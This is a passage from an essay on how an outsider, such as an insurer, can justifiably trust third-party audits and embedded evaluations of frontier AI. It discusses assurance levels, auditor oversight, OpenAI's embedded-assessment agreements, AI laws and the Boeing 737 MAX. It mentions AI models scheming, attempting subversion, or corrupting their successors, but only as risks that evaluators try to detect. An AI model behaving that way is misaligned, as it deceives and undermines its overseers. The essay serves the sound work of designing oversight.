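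Sanford Goldberg has argued that small children already learn this way. A three-year-old can hardly tell a reliable speaker from an unreliable one, but the adults around her do the checking that reductionists ask for by keeping some speakers away and correcting others.

Joseph Shieber goes further, arguing that the reliability of a whole system of people can justify a hearer's belief. He draws on Charles Babbage's account of how the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced an enormous set of mathematical tables in the 1790s. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, several skilled calculators turned them into simple steps, and 60 to 80 clerks did the sums. Most of the clerks knew only how to add and subtract. The tables were reliable because of how de Prony had divided the work, so their users didn't need to assess individual clerks.

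Institutions can also make silence more informative. Goldberg has examined the common thought that if something were true, I would have heard about it by now. Suppose evaluators detect 70% of dangerous models and publish 90% of what they detect, and the insurer hears about half of what they publish. She would hear about only 31.5% of dangerous models. Even if nobody raises false alarms, hearing nothing should lower her estimate of the chance that a particular model is dangerous from 20% to only about 15%. If a law made evaluators publish every finding in a register that she reads, hearing nothing would lower it to 7%.

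### Does this only move the regress up a level?

The insurer would also depend on other people for what it knows about the inspectors and the regulator, which Fricker's version of reductionism allows. On the stricter version, the insurer's trust is still unchecked, but it is now placed in an overseer rather than an evaluator.

Even so, the swap can be worth making. Suppose she thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be faithful, always publishing its true result, or biased, publishing its true result only half the time and otherwise saying "clean". After a clean report in the base case, she should estimate an 11% chance of danger. Now suppose an oversight body accredits 90% of faithful evaluators and 30% of biased ones. If it has accredited this evaluator, her estimate falls to 9.2%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the body accredits everyone who applies, her estimate still falls,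 but only to 10.3%. Oversight of honesty could never bring it below 7.3%, because a faithful evaluator with the same tests still misses 30% of dangerous models.

Shieber would probably reply that a layperson doesn't have to establish any of this, provided the system works. But then, as on Lackey's view, her justification depends on something she may be unable to detect, in this case whether the overseer is competent or approves evaluators without checking them. Institutions do at least leave more evidence that a layperson can find. Revoked licences and court judgments are public, they often involve people with opposing interests, and one overseer's record covers many evaluators.

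### How much an audit takes on trust

Readers of an attestation need to know how much of it depends on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At a low level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company.

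| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? | What a favourable audit would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the developer's information | Yes, the best of current practice | The system did well in the tests described, if the developer's information was right |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information and assesses the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The company's safety practices held up when the auditor looked, barring serious deception |
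| AAL-3 | Few of the developer's claims | Not yet | The same, with much less need to trust the developer |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would allow serious deception | Not yet | The developer has not misled the auditor about anything important |

A level describes the audit and is not a safety grade for the AI system. An AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Even a favourable AAL-4 audit could rule out only deception by the developer, and an honest developer and its auditor may both overlook the same danger.

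AAL-4 is hard to reach because an auditor would have to rule out things it was never shown, such as an undisclosed training run on computers elsewhere. The insurer should therefore assume that every report she can read today depends on trusting the developer about something important. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic used interviews and internal records and looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, but it covered only one question about the company.

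Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Under such a rule, Apollo's July finding would have been marked as out of date for ChatGPT users when OpenAI put a different model called GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August. That would have helped readers more than a higher assurance level, and it would have taken very little effort.

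### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to keep auditors honest. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. Staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce co-wrote the paper in their own names. These staff are asking for stricter supervision of their employers, but also for rules that would bring those employers more work.

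The PCAOB inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the files from a selection of audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023 they found too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed, and in 2024 they found too little in 39%. For the four biggest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. Since inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, the rate for all audits is probably lower. Too little evidence also doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, because an auditor can approve accurate accounts without checking them thoroughly enough.

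There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that admitted the PCAOB's inspectors with auditors in countries that refused them. Both groups audited companies that sold shares in the United States. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated their earnings less. Countries were not randomly assigned to allow inspections, so other differences between them could explain part of these results.

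The model has also failed when auditors knew in advance which audits would be inspected, since such inspections give outsiders little reason to trust the audits that nobody inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four biggest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly from people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG. KPMG's staff then altered their files on some of those audits, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty.

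An overseer of this kind also needs political support to survive. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to another agency, but that provision was dropped in the Senate.

A similar body for AI could catch an evaluator that skipped its tests or hid an alarming result. It would have much more trouble identifying an honest evaluator whose tests can't detect scheming. Accounting inspectors compare an audit with long-established standards, but there is no agreed standard for a sufficient test of scheming. For now, such a body could tell the insurer much more about evaluators' honesty and care than about how often their tests detect scheming.

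### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer, could directly improve the detection of problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as a problem that nobody could have caught by testing the finished model. A misaligned model might also try to corrupt its successor. Detecting this depends partly on the company's monitoring, which an outsider can't test through a public product.

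In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they would give evaluators access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he did so after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had said it would set up such a programme.

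Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its first condition is that evaluators be independent and keep full editorial control. They shouldn't have other significant business with the developer or accept rewards that depend on their findings. Companies should also bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.

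Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process that protects only certain interests, such as security and privacy. The company mustn't retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, including through the courts. Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection.

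*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, divides the design of an assessment into seven questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends that developers start now with assessments covering the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also recommends running the assessments continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

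OpenAI published its own principles in the same month. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and ask whether its training methods reward deception. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A delay for repairs makes sense when a finding would help attackers. But people who read the report after the repair need to know what the evaluator originally found, or they will mistake a repaired model for one that never had the fault.

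### OpenAI's first agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo is to study subversion. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, it could make the models safer without giving outsiders much reason to believe they are safe.

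Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

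The agreements compare best with the open letter on variety, since OpenAI chose four organisations with different skills. Transluce also takes no payment beyond computing costs and equipment, keeps editorial control, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides every request for more access, and can ask for any non-public information to be redacted, a much broader right than the letter allows.

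OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with hosting credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, though he agrees the promise remains unmet.

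In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, saying the company had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended, and said discussions were continuing. If Meinke is right, Apollo could say something about whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but almost nothing about whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them, which it had also set out to assess.

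The quarrel counts in favour of Apollo's independence. An evaluator that mainly wanted to be invited back would hardly have complained in public during the first month. The insurer should therefore trust Apollo a little more on what it does examine, but expect it to examine less. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed at what he called an attempt to influence its decisions. That isn't retaliation, but Apollo will have noticed it, because it needs OpenAI's permission for its next request.

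### What the law requires

These agreements are all voluntary, but in July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first such law in any American state. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, so none can yet support a claim that a system is safe.

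If the law requires an audit each year and everyone knows it, a developer can't quietly cancel an unwelcome one. The audit's value depends on whether the auditor tests the models or only compares the company's conduct with its own written policies. A developer that perfectly follows a weak policy could pass the second kind of audit every year.

The European Union relies on a code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers may sign to show they are meeting their duties under its AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their own assessment.

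The code is voluntary, but it rests on binding duties under the Act, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A developer that signed the code may still have used one of the exceptions to outside testing, so a reader in Europe would need to check that before assuming an outsider tested a particular model.

A legal requirement can also achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system may protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed what employers do. Researchers checked 391 employers for compliance and found published audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their own tools were covered, so a missing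 audit could mean that an employer had no such tool or that it had ignored the law.

### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

An insurer who reads a warning from last spring needs to know whether the developer has since fixed the problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers had responded to evaluators' findings. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 as unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a real safety hazard, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk.

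No specific and proportionate public response from the company was found for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said explicitly that it was responding to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Developers may have fixed many of the other 86% of serious findings without crediting the evaluator, or kept quiet about a repair to avoid helping attackers. But a reader can't tell a silent repair from no repair. In the base case, a model that draws an alarm has a 78% chance of being dangerous. If developers silently and completely fix half of the dangerous models that evaluators catch, the chance falls to 39%, and the insurer would have to use that figure for both fixed and unfixed models.

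The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up, like those regulators have for food, drugs and transport. These procedures would give readers better information even if they changed nothing in the models. When a developer publicly repairs a fault that an evaluator reported, it confirms that the fault was real and so adds to the evaluator's track record, which is otherwise very hard to build.

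### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the kind of oversight that reformers want for AI, and the 737 MAX shows how it can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it has long delegated much of the detailed work to employees on the manufacturer's payroll, who act on the FAA's behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

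Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA officials who made important safety decisions did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which led the FAA to leave the software out of its report on pilot training. Congressional investigators found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported perceiving undue pressure.

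The FAA also failed after the first 737 MAX crash. Its own analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Many other countries' regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's judgement, so their approvals added much less independent evidence than the same number of separate reviews would have.

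A passenger who boarded a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 trusting the FAA's certification was largely taking Boeing's word without knowing it. Her trust was still reasonable, because American passenger airlines had not had a fatal crash since 2009. That record was good evidence about the system in general, even though she was wrong about this aircraft. AI evaluation has no comparable record, so a reader who relies on an institution that merely resembles the FAA has much less reason to trust it.

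Unlike Boeing's representatives, embedded evaluators work for outside organisations and publish under their own names, and Apollo has already complained about its access. But they could repeat the mistake over MCAS if they assess one version of a system and are never told that it has changed. They could also spot a problem and find, as with the FAA's analysis, that nobody with authority acts on it in time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

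### Which features should make a difference?

An institution gives the insurer a reason to believe an evaluator only if its requirements are harder for bad evaluators to meet than for good ones. Penalties can create this difference when they are large and likely enough. Suppose an evaluator would gain £200,000 in future work by suppressing an alarm. If inspectors reopen one report in 20 and always notice a suppressed alarm, the penalty has to exceed £4 million to make suppression unprofitable. If they reopen one in four, it has to exceed only £800,000. Many evaluators couldn't pay either sum, so the threat of losing accreditation might deter them more than a fine.

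Inspectors have to choose evaluations at random, or at least keep their choice secret, as the KPMG case shows. It also helps if they repeat some of the tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they remeasured the pollution, instead of only reading the file. The insurer could then learn something about detection rates as well as honesty.

Liability gives an evaluator something to lose when a clean report turns out to be wrong. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* suggests that evaluators should carry professional indemnity insurance once the market offers it. An insurer would then have to judge how likely the evaluator was to make an expensive mistake, with its own money at stake. But an evaluator who fears lawsuits may write conclusions so vague that nobody could prove them wrong. And if only developers can afford to sue, liability will discourage evaluators from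 raising alarms more than from giving false reassurance.

Freedom to publish is probably the most useful thing evaluators can have now, because it doesn't require a new regulator. Rivals, journalists and other scientists can look for mistakes when evaluators can describe their methods, their limits and what the developer refused. This works only if some of those people know enough to object and have enough access to check.

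Other official-looking features give a reader very little reason to trust an evaluator. Anyone can write a code of ethics, and a register that lists everyone who pays a fee doesn't help readers tell good evaluators from bad ones. Partnership on AI recommends codes and registers, but it also recommends complaints procedures and the publication of disciplinary outcomes, which are much more informative. Having an evaluator work in the developer's office is a reason for trust only if she can see the relevant records and tell outsiders what she found.
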